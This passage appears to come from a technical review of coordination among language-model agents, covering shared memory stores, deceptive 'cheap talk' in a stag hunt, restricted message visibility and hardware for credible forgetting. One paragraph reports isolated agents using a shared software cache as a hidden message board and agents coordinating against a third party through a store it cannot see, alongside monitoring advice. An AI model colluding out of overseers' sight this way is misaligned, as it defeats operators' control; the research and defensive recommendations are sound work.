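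The guarantee also requires participants to remember everything they receive and to follow the protocol. An agent free to choose could have the same doubt as a player in the email game whenever its level equalled the roll, because the other agent might be one level lower. Having ordinary code store the roll and the levels and decide whether to commit would therefore be safer than leaving this to a language model and its summaries.

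### Agents that find a shared store useful

Agents can benefit from a shared store without being told that it is shared. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) show this in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Each run had four copies of the same model working on short arithmetic tasks. One copy had to find the digit sum of 861298 (34) and another that of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1326, but neither had the other's number. The prompt described the store as a place to save intermediate work and did not mention other agents.

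In the main test of what caused the coordination, they varied whether the store was really shared and whether the prompt told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Two researchers ran the test on separately built systems, with 50 runs for each condition. These are the numbers of runs for GPT-6 Astra, one for each system:

| Store | Told to check again | At least one of the pair saved a result | Both answered correctly |
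|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 28 and 23 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | No | 27 and 20 | 0 and 0 |

The sentence about checking again mattered because of timing. Every agent in the pair looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and the partner typically saved its result one step later. With the sentence, nearly all of the agents looked again and found the result. Without it, none looked again after the partner had written, and the number of runs in which an agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 on both systems.

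The agents saved their results about as often in a private store as in a shared one, so the rate of saving does not show that they were writing for each other. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's entry and found an explicit reference to another party in only 21 cases.

Models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. In the main study of nine models, Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved its half of the problem in 100 runs on the original system, and no agent read another's entry. But when the researchers put the partner's value in the store beforehand, both agents answered correctly in all 50 runs on each system. So a model that doesn't coordinate in one setup may coordinate once the store contains something useful.

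The results have some limits. The tasks named the missing values, which gave the agents a shared set of labels. GPT-5.4-mini coordinated much less often on one system than on the other, partly because the first rejected many replies over their format. The agents also had little to lose by trusting an entry, so the experiment shows how they find information but not whether they would risk playing B in the email game.

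Agents can also use a shared record to coordinate in ways its operators don't want. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite METR's August 2026 investigation, which described supposedly isolated agents using a shared software cache as a message board to organise themselves. Starting each agent with an empty context does not prevent this if the agents can read what others have left in the environment. Punishers like those in Bavly and Peretz's game could likewise coordinate against a third player through a shared store that the third player cannot see.

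Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving agents separate memory stores unless sharing is intended. For shared stores, they recommend giving each agent its own named area and logging who wrote each entry. Monitors can then look for agents that read one another's entries, but should ignore an agent that only rereads its own entry after another agent has overwritten it. In one test, such accidents accounted for most of the apparent coordination by GPT-5-nano.

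### False signals and restricted visibility

Agents that know about each other can also send misleading messages. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four language models play five rounds of a stag hunt. In each round, every player announced one word and then chose stag or hare. Stag gave each player 10 if all four chose it and nothing to those who chose it otherwise, while hare always gave 3. Stag is therefore the better choice only if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that all three other players choose it. If they choose independently, each must be about 67 per cent likely to choose stag.

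In some games, a programmed player always announced "stag" and then chose hare. The group could not succeed in these games, so the models' individual choices are more informative than its zero success rate. The other players chose stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second and 38 per cent in the fifth, although the full history was in their prompts. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.3 tended to keep choosing stag and averaged 0.45 a round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually switched to hare for good and averaged 2.42. In one recorded game, after four rounds of failure, Qwen interpreted the repeated friendly words as a sign of growing trust. These models are fairly old, and each condition had only 20 games.

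When the programmed player defected only half the time, the others were slower to give up on stag, and chose it in 61 per cent of their turns. The programmed player earned slightly more than they did, 2.64 a round compared with 2.37.

El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages each player could see when every player was a language model. In a ring, each player saw only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, a central player saw everything and the others saw only the centre's messages. In one version the prompt described these restrictions, and in another it did not. These are the percentages of rounds in which all four players chose stag:

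| Messages visible | Prompt describes visibility | Prompt does not |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 100 |
| Neighbours' (ring) | 5 | 100 |
| Centre's (star) | 0 | 80 |

They conclude that players fail because they reason about messages they know they cannot see. But the prompts also differed in other ways. The prompt that described the restrictions asked players to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, while the other prompt left out the number of players and hid unseen players' past actions. Even with no messages hidden, cooperation was 30 percentage points lower under the prompt that described the restrictions, so wording may explain part of the gap.

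This does not mean operators should hide restrictions from their agents. Players who don't know that anyone is out of sight may cooperate easily, but they would have trouble noticing an unseen defector. In Dulleck's model, Ada's lost count helps only because Ben knows about it. Disclosing a limit helps if it gives the other side a reason to expect cooperation, but may hurt if it only gives agents a new worry.

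### Making forgetting credible

Others have little reason to trust an agent's promise to forget if the agent can keep a secret copy. Schlegel and Sun discuss hardware that could make such promises more credible. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change the program running there. Remote attestation gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running. A one-time program runs once and then deletes its secrets.

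One example shows why a seller might want to forget a customer. The customer may buy the same item today and tomorrow, and the most he would pay each day is the same amount, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seller who remembers him charges 0.3 today, then tomorrow charges 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. Anticipating this, he buys today only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him, and the seller earns 0.45 on average. A seller who forgets him charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.50 on average.

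In the email game, Ada's operator could run a program that cannot tell a count of 17 messages from a count of 18, and let Ben verify this. The protected program would have to control the final action as well as the count. Otherwise, the operator could count the incoming messages, even if they were encrypted, and block the program's choice of B when the true count was 17.

Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that attackers can extract information from these environments by observing signals such as timing and memory access. An operator could also keep copies of the data outside them, and a shared store could return information that the agent has deleted. It may be easier to prove that an agent never received some information than that it has forgotten it. For example, a third party that both sides trust could run Ada's counter and send her only "17 or 18".

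The more the other party could lose, the more convincing the proof of forgetting has to be. In the email game, Ben needs only a 5.2 per cent chance that Ada has really lost count. Alice trusts Bobble if the chance that it forgets is more than 1 per cent, because with the original payoffs she loses very little if it takes the money. If the theft left her with −10 instead of 0, that chance would have to be about 91 per cent.

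### How well supported the recommendations are

Some of the recommendations follow from theorems, but only under the theorems' assumptions. Others come from experiments on small tasks, and several are conjectures that nobody has tested in deployed systems.

| Recommendation | Basis | Main condition or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of confirmations and tell both agents the limit | Theorem | Never committing is still an equilibrium |
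| Repeat one message instead of asking for more confirmations | Calculation from the one-message game | Failures must be independent |
| Use a random cutoff if an attacker may block messages | Theorem | The attacker must not see the roll, and the agents must follow the protocol |
| Separate stores that agents should not share, and log who writes to the others | Experiment | The tests used small tasks and copies of one model |
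| Check announcements against past actions | Experiment | The models were old, and one defector was enough to make the whole group fail |
| Let ordinary code decide when to commit | Conjecture | The code may contain errors of its own |
| Put an expiry date on complaints in summaries | Conjecture based on theorems about forgiving automata | A partner may learn to wait for the date |
| Use protected hardware to prove a memory limit | Conjecture based on a formal model | Copies and counts outside the hardware must not affect the action |
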